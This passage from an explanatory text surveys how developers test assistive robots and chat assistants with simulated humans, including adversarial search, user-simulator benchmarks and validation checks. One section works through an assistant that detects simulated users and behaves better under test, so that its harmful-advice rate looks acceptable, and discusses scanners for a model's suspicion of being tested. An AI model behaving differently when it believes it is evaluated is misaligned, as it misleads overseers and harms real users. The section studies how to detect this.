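In these tests, someone has to think of each kind of person in advance, as Suman and colleagues did when they invented the resident for whom their smart home worked badly. A search algorithm can look for such people automatically, but if it may choose any behaviour, it will find people who throw themselves at the robot, and almost every robot fails with them. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, He, Erickson and colleagues (2023) therefore use a method called RIGID to search for behaviour that makes the robot fail but still looks natural.

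They tested it on a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is on the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows where. Both are rewarded when the robot scratches the right place and penalised when it touches the person elsewhere. RIGID works as follows:

1. The researchers train a simulated human and a robot together, then freeze the human. They train a new robot to help this human, and it succeeds almost every time.
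2. They record 40 short interactions between the two, about ten minutes in total. These recordings define natural movement.
3. They start training a second simulated human to lower the robot's reward. At the same time, a neural network called a discriminator learns to distinguish this human's movements from the recorded ones.
4. The second human loses points when the discriminator can easily tell its movements apart from the recordings. A weight, written λ, determines how much this counts.
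5. They repeat the training with many values of λ and plot each resulting human by how natural its movements are and how badly the robot does.

In step 4, the second human maximises

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from natural movement)

Suppose there are only three ways to move. With normal movement, the robot earns 100 and the difference is 0. Stretching out the arm reduces the robot's reward to 20, with a difference of 2. Flailing reduces it to 0, with a difference of 10.

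| λ | Normal | Stretching | Flailing | The search finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −22 | −10 | Flailing |
| 10 | −100 | −40 | −100 | Stretching |
| 50 | −100 | −120 | −500 | Normal |

A developer learns most from the middle row, because few people flail at a robot as in the first row, and the robot has already learned to handle the normal movement in the last. Nobody knows in advance which value of λ will produce the movements in the middle row, so the researchers try values from 0.00001 to 10, adding more where a small change in λ suddenly makes the movements much more natural. One robot required 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor time.

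The outermost points on the plot form the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows how badly the robot can perform at each level of naturalness. A robust robot fails only when people move very unnaturally. The area under the frontier summarises robustness in one number, with a smaller area meaning a more robust robot. This number can hide a single dangerous movement, so He and colleagues advise also looking at the whole curve.

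The robot that almost always succeeded with its training partner failed often when movements had a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 means that the discriminator cannot tell them from the recordings. An ordinary test with the training partner would have missed these failures. The researchers then compared four ways of training a robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate in ordinary use |
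|---|---|---|
| One simulated human | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated humans | 0.584 | 83% |
| Many itch positions, with a learned summary of the human's behaviour (PALM) | 0.668 | 95% |
| One simulated human, then failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

Training with three humans made the robot more robust but worse at its normal job. The paper's text says that both existing methods improved robustness, but in its table PALM has a larger area than the robot trained with one human. The last robot, which trained on failures that RIGID found, has the best figures in both columns. Its low area is partly circular evidence of robustness, because the test was based on the same kind of search. A fairer comparison would also use another method to look for failures.

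The researchers checked the frontier with people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used two of the robots normally, and one researcher tried to make the robots fail. For the same degree of naturalness, RIGID had found movements that caused worse failures than any of these people caused. The researcher found the first robot easier to break because extending an arm was enough, and RIGID had also given that robot the larger area. In a separate comparison, 15 people judged RIGID's movements to be about as close to the recordings as the newcomers' movements with similar scores.

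This is good evidence that RIGID finds failures that people miss. The evidence that it predicts how robots will perform in use is weaker, because it comes from two robots and one author's impression. The main limitation is that the recordings come from a simulated human, so "natural" means similar to how that simulated human moves. Someone with a tremor or a stiff shoulder may need such a robot more than most, yet the discriminator could score their movements as unnatural, and a developer might dismiss the failures those movements cause. Recordings of real users would help, and the method allows them. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it can't detect a movement that is unusual only in its timing.

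### Testing with many simulated partners

A developer can also test a controller with a whole population of simulated people instead of searching for difficult ones. Averaging over several human models reduces the selection bias described at the start of the section, provided that the models make different mistakes. With four unrelated models, each with an error of 5 points, the average has an error of 2.5, and the winner of 20 controllers looks 4.7 points too good, compared with 9.3 for a single model. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the winner still looks 8.6 points too good. Forty versions of the same model with slightly different numbers may therefore reduce the bias less than two models based on different ideas about people.

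An average can also hide harm to a few people, as with the four residents of the smart home. A controller that scores 90 with nine simulated people and 10 with the tenth averages 82, which is higher than the average of a controller that scores 80 with all ten. A developer concerned about harm would therefore compare the lowest scores as well.

Researchers have also built standard simulated partners so that different groups can test their agents under the same conditions. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides four partners, fitted to a large collection of human games, for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. On games left out of the training data, the partners predicted human moves about as well as networks trained purely to imitate people. In 50,000 simulated games, they also scored nearly the same as people on two measures of playing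 style.

In those 50,000 games, however, the simulated partners played with copies of themselves. Artificial players have invented their own codes in Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues mention one in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. A simulated partner can match human style in ordinary games and still react to such a code differently from a person, and the check on playing style would not reveal this.

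Some recent studies have used real people to test agents trained on populations of partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an agent that infers what kind of partner it has and adapts during the game. It was tested with 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds. Teams scored significantly higher with the adaptive agent than with either GAMMA, an existing method, or an agent trained as a single best response to a population of partners. Participants also trusted the adaptive agent more than the single best response.

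Such studies show which of a few agents people do best with, but not how often tests with simulated partners would have ranked the same agent first. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers usually rank agents by pairing them with simulated partners, and rarely test whether the ranking holds with people. In its own planned test, which has not yet taken place, 100 people will play a game alone and with four types of agent, using ten versions of each type. The analysis will compare the agents relative to each person's own baseline.

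## Language models as simulated users

Developers can test a chat assistant with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The simulator needs little or no data about people and can talk about anything from a lost parcel to a maths problem. Two recent studies replaced the simulator with hundreds of real people in a well-known test, and the assistant's success rate changed.

### What goes into the prompt

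The simplest user simulator is an ordinary chat model with written instructions that specify a goal, some facts that the assistant can't see, often a persona, and a rule for when to stop. In one example from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the model plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The private facts are the customer's name, postcode and order number, and that the customer would exchange only the thermostat if the shop had no suitable keyboard. The persona is a single remark that the customer is detail-oriented.

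Personas can be much longer. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), each simulated user has a profile with nine attributes, including age, personality and spending habits. The task adds constraints, such as the length of a trip. After every reply from the assistant, the program prompts the simulated user to decide whether to end the conversation.

Developers also have to stop the model from sounding like an assistant. The prompt in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) limits most messages to two sentences and excludes greetings and most pleasantries. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes three kinds of simulated user, each meant to be more lifelike than the last. The first has only a role and a goal, and is the most common because it requires no human data. The second copies its opening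 message from a real user, and the third adds a trait such as impatience, drawn at random from a list.

Giving a language model examples of real messages makes its style more realistic, but not necessarily other aspects of its conversation. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 14 such examples raised the stylistic similarity between simulated and real messages from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. But the simulated players of the board game Othello still named exact squares and did several things in one message more often than people did. The researchers therefore went back to using real participants' messages to test how users' behaviour affects the assistant.

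### Training a model on real users' messages

A developer can also train a model to write what users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used 343,951 conversations between real people and ChatGPT. An assistant normally learns to predict the reply to a user's message. Their model, UserLM, learns to predict the user's messages instead:

1. GPT-4o reads each conversation and summarises the user's goal in general terms.
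2. UserLM learns to produce the user's first message from this goal.
3. It learns to produce each later message from the goal and the conversation so far.
4. After the assistant's last reply, it learns to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

The summary of the user's goal has to be vague, because a simulator given a fully detailed goal just repeats it, and one given no goal can't be steered towards a task. Simulators also worked better when they were built from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

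*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes training the simulator further with reinforcement learning. A classifier learns to distinguish real messages from simulated ones, and the simulator is rewarded when the classifier labels its messages as real. According to the paper, this can reward monotony. If 60 per cent of real users answer a question with "yes" and the rest write something less predictable, a classifier that sees one message at a time may rate "yes" as the most human answer. A simulator that always writes "yes" would then score higher than real people. The paper's remedy is a classifier that compares whole collections of messages and is updated each time the simulator changes.

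The reward in this training measures how human a message looks. It is not the simulated customer's reward function, so it doesn't specify how much the customer wants the thermostat.

### Assumptions that cannot be read off

Anyone who doubted Suman's resident C could look up its comfort band of 0.25 and argue about it. A user simulator makes the same kinds of assumption about a person, but most of them have no number attached:

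| Assumption | Human model with a reward function | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | The reward function | The goal and persona in words, plus tendencies from the model's training |
| How patient the person is | The discount factor, γ | A word such as "impatient", or nothing |
| How reliably the person chooses | The choice rule and β | The probabilities the model gives to possible messages |
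| How the person adapts | The learning rule and α | The way the model reacts to earlier messages |

A developer could still measure some of these. For example, the developer could test a simulated customer's patience by having an assistant ask five needless questions in each of a hundred conversations and counting how often the customer leaves. But a customer who leaves after five questions about an order might tolerate ten about an address. With an explicit reward function, the developer would know whether the model treats the two differently. The last row of the table is just as uncertain. Unless the developer supplies a record of earlier conversations, the simulated customer starts each one with no memory of earlier failures.

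Some of the simulator's apparent goals come from its training as an assistant. Naous and colleagues had a simulated user ask a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39 per cent of these conversations and tried to answer the question in the rest. UserLM stayed in the role in 94 per cent. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which simulators reverted to long, polite, cooperative messages, and says this leads benchmarks to overestimate assistants. In the terms used earlier, such a simulated customer has the wrong reward function, even though no one explicitly specified it.

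### 451 people in the simulator's place

τ-bench ("tau-bench") tests customer-service assistants for an airline and an online shop. The assistant can search and change a database, and has to follow the company's rules. Normally, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these people with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the assistant throughout.

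To summarise the comparison, they defined the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, how much information users give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to problems. Each of these is an average of several measures, and each measure compares a simulator's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

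For example, people used three words or fewer in 29 per cent of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1 per cent. This gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. Polite expressions appeared in 15.3 per cent of people's turns and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48.

The fifth score measures how closely the assistant's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and take the absolute difference between the two rates at each level. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and the score is 100 minus this error in percentage points. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the conversations match those of the people who had them.

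| Score | People, compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
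| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. Better assistants were not reliably better simulators, so developers can't assume that the next model will solve the problem.

In one of the conversations, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, later admitted not knowing which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said at once that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. When an assistant made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often apologised or suggested another approach.

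Cooperative customers make the assistant's job easier. It succeeded with 63.6 per cent of the human customers, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time. If the pass mark were 70 per cent, the assistant would pass with the simulator that gave the highest rate but fail with people. This would be a false pass, with an evaluation gap of about 14 points.

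The index is a poor guide to this gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, yet its outcome score of 91.9 is as high as the score from comparing one group of people with another. GPT-5.1 behaves much more like a person but predicts outcomes less well. A developer who only wants to know how often an assistant will succeed might do better with the less human-like simulator. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the parts separately.

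The behaviour formula can also distort the comparison, because it measures relative rather than absolute differences. In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8 per cent of their turns and the simulator never did. Clarification therefore scores 0, although the difference is less than one turn in a hundred. Politeness scores 40, although the difference is far more noticeable, with the simulator polite in 44 per cent of its turns and people in 11 per cent. All of these measures compare averages over many conversations, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that such measures can miss a simulated user who pursues the wrong goal.

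### Generous ratings and a strict database

A simulator often also rates the assistant. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants and scored the experience more favourably. Its average was 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for whether the assistant seemed human, a gap of over half the scale, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for using the assistant again. But it was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the task had been completed.

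Simulated users are not always more generous than people, though. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then built a simulated twin of each person from their background. The twins gave more cautious satisfaction ratings than the people did. They matched people well on whether to buy anything, but only about 2 per cent of them chose the same product as their human counterpart. A developer can't correct simulated ratings by subtracting a fixed amount, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the setting.

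τ-bench itself doesn't use ratings. It checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, and this check also disagrees with people. Participants considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed it successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed it unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants aren't always right either. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the company's rules forbid, and the database check should then fail the assistant. But a developer who replaces simulated users with real ones and keeps the same check has solved only half of the problem.

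The study's human data also has limits. Participants played customers and had nothing of their own at stake, and most spoke English as their first language. The researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had not played their role properly. In a check of 51 conversations, it wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the people in the wrongly rejected conversations were mostly terse or careless, the remaining participants would be less so than real customers, and the true difference between real customers and simulators would be larger than the study measured.

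### The same test in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues used only the shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They first changed nothing but the simulator, on all 115 tasks:

| Simulated customer | Assistant's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by almost 9 points, so a company could make its assistant look that much better just by choosing a different simulator.

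They then chose 18 tasks for people to try, based on five earlier runs of each task with GPT-4o as the customer. Three tasks had no successes, three had one, and so on up to three with five, so the simulated success rate was 50 per cent. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and each did four tasks. The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

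| Participants | Success rate with people | Simulated rate minus this rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation predicted the average success rate almost perfectly because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out, but the calibration error was 11.7 points. Among all American participants, the assistant succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded 39 per cent of the time.

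The average was also wrong for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant served them worse than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation did not reveal this. The difference was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rate was 52 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 33 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The overall difference remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. However, every participant in one group was White and every participant in the other was Black, so dialect alone may not explain the difference. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

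The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. With simulated customers, the assistant alone caused 49 per cent of the failures and the customer alone 40 per cent. With people, the assistant caused about 24 per cent and the customer 62 per cent, for example through a misunderstanding or by following only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's mistakes and neglect how it handles confused customers.

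### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that assistants tend to do better with them than with people. In a comparison with 146 people, using different tasks from those two studies, Wang and colleagues found that simulated users were more likely than people to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people tended to work step by step.

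With GPT-4o as the customer, Zhou and colleagues found a calibration error of 9.6 points, while Seshadri and colleagues found 15.1 for their American participants. The studies used different assistants, tasks and participants, but some of the gap may be noise. At each level of difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues compared people with only 15 simulated conversations, five for each of three tasks, and a success rate based on 15 conversations can easily be wrong by 10 points. Zhou and colleagues also compared groups of people with each other and found an error of 8.1 points, so GPT-4o's 9.6 is only slightly worse than a second group of people would be. Seshadri and colleagues report no such baseline.

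Noise also affects the finding that simulation underestimates assistants on the hardest tasks. If an assistant's true success rate on a task is 20 per cent with the simulator, it has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. The task would then be classed as impossible, and any success with people would make it look as though simulation had underestimated the assistant. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is less affected, because a measured rate of 60 per cent can be too high or too low. Neither weakness explains the difference between dialects, since the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

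Both teams tried to improve their simulators with better instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its turns that expressed uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

When Seshadri and colleagues instructed the simulated customer to be less polite, the calibration error fell for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and rose for the other two groups. Of the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level of difficulty, which the researchers take as a sign that simulation is sensitive to the prompt. But the shift is weak evidence, because a task with a 50% chance of success would change level about three times in four if they repeated the five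 runs with the same prompt. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country reduced the error for India by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

### Harder is not always more realistic

If prompted simulators are too easy on assistants, a simulator that makes assistants fail more often may seem more realistic. Naous and colleagues conclude this about UserLM-8B, the larger version of their model. They had simulated users ask GPT-4o for help with 65 maths and programming problems. The assistant scored 74.6 per cent when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8B did.

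UserLM-8B does resemble people in several ways. Its opening messages were about as varied as theirs, and it was much better than prompted models at recognising when a conversation should end. But no people attempted these 65 problems, so the study doesn't show which of the two scores is closer to what the assistant would achieve with real users. The lower score may be due to realistic vagueness, but also to missing information or changes to the problem. UserLM-8B revealed only about 76 per cent of the information in the original problem, compared with about 85 per cent for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own, such as a ban on certain built-in functions.

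Results on τ-bench support the less favourable explanation, at least for customer service. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index, and the assistant succeeded less often with it than with people. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and its messages contained almost twice as many order numbers and similar codes as people's messages did. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators and attribute the low success rates with all of them to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A test with such a simulator could produce a false fail.

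### Whether the assistant can tell

Prompted simulators are easy to detect. Naous and colleagues ran opening messages through Pangram, a program that estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. Its estimates averaged 90 per cent for real users and 80 per cent for UserLM-8B, but not much more than 3 per cent for any prompted model. *ConvApparel* (2026), a collection of conversations with shopping assistants, lists clues for a language model that judges whether a user is real. Simulated users tend to write well-formed sentences, give formulaic reasons for rejecting a product and respond directly to every message, whereas people contradict themselves and may leave abruptly.

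Clues that a user is simulated can distort test results if the assistant detects them and behaves differently. Suppose an assistant gives harmful advice in 10 per cent of conversations with people, but in only 1 per cent when it detects a simulated user. If it detects 80 per cent of simulated users, the test shows a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent. The assistant would pass a test with a limit of 3 per cent, although it gives real users harmful advice more than three times as often as the limit allows.

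*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two checks for tests of this kind. In one, a language model compares a test conversation with a real one and picks the more realistic. In the other, a scanner searches each transcript for signs that the tested model suspects a test. The scanner can find only suspicions the model puts into words, so the model may have recognised the test even if the scanner finds nothing.

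To test whether an assistant recognises simulated users without saying so, a developer could give it the same requests in a simulator's words and in real users' words. A difference in behaviour wouldn't prove recognition, because simulated requests are often clearer and more complete, which would make the assistant do better even if it treated every user alike. The developer would have to rewrite the real requests to contain the same information as the simulated ones, so that they differed only in style.

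An assistant trained with simulated users may also come to depend on their habits, even if it doesn't detect that it is being tested. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* warns that the assistant may improve only with synthetic users. As a safeguard, the paper suggests using the assistant's own model, or a similar one, as the classifier that the simulator has to fool. The simulator then learns to remove the differences from real people that this model can detect, but differences that the model can't detect may remain.

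## Checking a human model against real people

The two τ-bench studies checked simulated customers in the most direct way, by replacing them with real people and measuring the assistant's success again. Few developers can afford to do this for every version of a controller, so they usually rely on cheaper checks that provide weaker evidence.

### Five checks

| Check | Question | What can still be wrong |
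|---|---|---|
| Next action | Does the model predict what a person does next? | Small errors can add up over a long run |
| Population patterns | Do averages match, such as the length of a session? | Errors in opposite directions can cancel out |
| Individual fidelity | Does a simulated person keep the goals of the person it stands for? | It may react wrongly to a controller that person never used |
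| Response to change | Does behaviour shift as people's does when the controller gets better or worse? | The shift may have the right direction but the wrong size |
| Controller scores | Do controllers get the same ranking, or the same scores, as with people? | The match may not hold for the next controller |

Balog and Zhai say the ultimate measure of a simulator is how well it predicts a system's performance with real users. For absolute scores, it helps to compare simulated and real users at each level of difficulty, as Seshadri and colleagues did, because their overall averages can match by chance.

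A model can pass the last check but fail earlier ones, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it played the customers in τ-bench. Passing the last check applies only to the assistant tested, so a developer with a new assistant also needs evidence that the model reacts properly to changes.

### Why predicting the next action is weak evidence

Total variation measures a human model's error as the largest difference between the model's and the person's probabilities for any set of actions. If a person overrides the thermostat in 5 per cent of steps and the model predicts 4 per cent, the total variation is 0.01.

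Let ε be the largest total variation at any step, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we run the person and the model side by side with the same controller and weather, matching their random choices as closely as the probabilities allow.

1. As long as the two have behaved identically, they face the same situation, and the chance that they act differently at the next step is at most ε.
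2. The chance that they have parted by step t is therefore at most tε.
3. Their rewards are equal until they part and differ by at most 1 afterwards, so their expected rewards at step t differ by at most tε.
4. Adding this up over T steps gives

score gap ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 50.5 points out of a possible 100. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the bound. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 point over 100 steps, ε would have to be below 0.0002. Estimating a probability near 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.0002 requires about 250,000 observations of the same situation.

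This is a worst case, and the actual gap depends on whether the effects of an error last. Suppose a controller runs for 100 steps and earns 1 point for every step it is switched on. At each step, the occupant has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off for good, which the model leaves out. The simulated score is 100, but the average score with the person is about 63. If the occupant only ever switches the controller off for a single step, the model is still wrong about one decision in a hundred, but the average score is 99.

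*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives a similar bound for programs that imitate an expert, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) concludes that growth with the square of the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that much depends on stability, which roughly means that the effects of a small deviation die away. A heated room is fairly stable in this sense because it returns to its set temperature, but an occupant's trust in the controller may not be.

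The bound also requires ε to be small with the controller under test. Recordings made with an old thermostat don't show how accurate the model is in situations that arise only with a new controller.

### Averages, individuals and reactions

Developers can compare simulated and real users on whole sessions instead of single actions, using statistics such as query length or the number of turns in a conversation. This can reveal errors that build up over a run. But two groups can have the same average for different reasons, so a close match on success rate is weak evidence that a simulator represents its users. In the comparison in *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), people succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and with one of the language models tested, the simulator that came closest to that rate had no persona. The paper argues that a simulator should also reproduce which interactions fail and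 how.

To check how closely a simulated user matches a particular person, a developer can take a recorded session, give the simulated user that person's goal and requirements, and let it talk to a new assistant. Hengguang Zhou, I-Hung Hsu and colleagues did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. One real user wanted an 8K image of a payment card and repeated this several times. The simulated user had the requirement in its profile but dropped it and approved a 1920 × 1080 pixel image.

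Another case is harder to judge. A real user starting a YouTube channel chose alternate history as its topic, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The researchers classify this as a major departure from the user's goal. But the new assistant had apparently suggested different ideas, and the real user might also have picked another topic if shown them. A recording shows how someone reacted to one assistant, and there may be no single right way to react to a different one.

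Some reactions are clearly wrong, though. The same simulated user asked two assistants for a logo and a banner. One delivered image files, and the other only wrote instructions to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect, so its feedback would not help a developer choose between the two assistants.

A developer can look for this problem with pairs of controllers whose difference is already known. Balog and Zhai describe a framework for search engines in which one engine in each pair should do better under certain conditions. A simulated user passes if it does better with that engine. An algorithm then estimates the reliability of the simulators and the pairs together. It gives a simulator a higher rating if it passes reliable pairs, and a pair a higher rating if reliable simulators pass it. This requires little human testing, but if most of the simulators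 make the same mistake, the algorithm may rate them as reliable.

### Ten deliberate defects

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the checks themselves, which they call a meta-evaluation. They replayed real sessions in which people and assistants had made things such as web apps, games and designs. They ran each session with a normal simulated user and with a deliberately defective one, keeping the opening message, files and assistant the same. A suite of checks detected a defect if the defective version scored reliably lower on at least one of the suite's measures.

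This test uses adapted versions of three earlier suites: SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and *VISTA* (2026). *VISTA* measures realism as consistency with the user's goal, profile and knowledge of the subject.

| Defect in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | *VISTA* | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one assistant | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays critical because the real user disliked the original assistant | Detected | Detected | Detected |
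| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States all requirements at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Drops the user's requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Debugs the assistant's work | Detected | Detected | Detected |
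| Switches language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Total detected | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Combining each suite's measures into one score made the results worse. The normal simulated user scored higher than the one told to approve broken work in only 29 to 37 per cent of pairs, with ties counted as half. SWE-Together's combined score, for example, treats fewer corrections and less frustration as better, so a user who approves everything scores well. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring simulated users would tend to keep the lenient ones, and testing with them would produce false passes.

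The researchers then built a new suite that compares rankings of assistants, population patterns and individual sessions. It detected all ten defects. However, they chose the defects and designed the suite themselves, in response to gaps they had found in the earlier suites. Defects chosen by another team would be a fairer test.

The new suite also misses some defects. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so a defect that cut their sessions short made them look more realistic and raised the suite's score for the mix of message types by 18 points out of 100. Only the comparison of individual sessions revealed this defect. The population measures perfectly separated normal users from a group in which everyone approved broken work, but none of them did better than chance when half of the group or less had this defect. This matters because a real simulator is more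 likely to be too lenient some of the time than all of the time.

Human raters who read the conversations did not do much better. When they compared normal and defective versions, they identified the defective one 56 per cent of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. Reading a few transcripts is therefore a poor way to catch these defects.

Finally, the researchers applied the suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions. The simulator that scored best on population patterns, with 87 out of 100, put about 26 of the 36 pairs of assistants in the right order. SimulatorArena's simulator scored only 79 but got about 30 pairs right. The reference order came from real users' reactions. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so errors in its labels could make the rankings agree more than they should.

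### When several simulators agree

Human models that give the same answer still need to be checked against real people, because they may share an error. If every model overstates support for a policy by 20 points, for example, they will agree perfectly but all be wrong. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether agreement between models could replace this check for survey answers. Six language models answered 60 questions in the role of people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with existing surveys. All six models shared 58 per cent of the variance in the errors.

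About 65 per cent of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. Disagreement between the models was therefore a better sign of an invalid estimate for differences between countries than for single countries. An invalid estimate showed more disagreement than a valid one 87 per cent of the time for differences, compared with 71 per cent for single countries. Even so, the estimated differences were off by 16.6 percentage points on average, against 19.9 for single countries, because each one combines the remaining errors from two countries.

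Correcting the estimates with human data helped more. Zerhoudi measured the error for each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the errors of unrelated questions increased the average error, so the improvement depended on using each question's own error.

An error in the human model may affect two controllers unequally, in which case subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove it. For example, a simulated customer who always volunteers order numbers helps an assistant that doesn't ask for them, but makes little difference to one that always asks. The simulation then makes the first assistant look better relative to the second than it would with real customers.

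### Correcting a score with a small human sample

A developer who needs an absolute score can measure the simulator's error on a few tasks and correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which combines a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots by running some tasks both in reality and in simulation. For a controller, the calculation is:

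corrected score = simulated score on many tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) on the paired tasks

Suppose an assistant succeeds on 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 other tasks, it succeeds 78 per cent of the time with the simulator and 62 per cent with people. The simulator overstates success by 16 points on these tasks, so the corrected score is 80 − 16 = 64 per cent.

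The uncertainty depends on how often the two results disagree. Suppose that, of the 100 paired tasks, the assistant passes 22 only in simulation and 6 only with people. If these count as −1 and +1, and the rest as 0, the average is −0.16 and the variance is 0.28 − 0.16² = 0.254. Dividing this variance by 100 gives 0.00254, and the 1,000 simulated tasks add 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.00016. The standard error is the square root of the sum, 0.052, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 10 points either side of 64.

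| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 80% | 78% to 82% |
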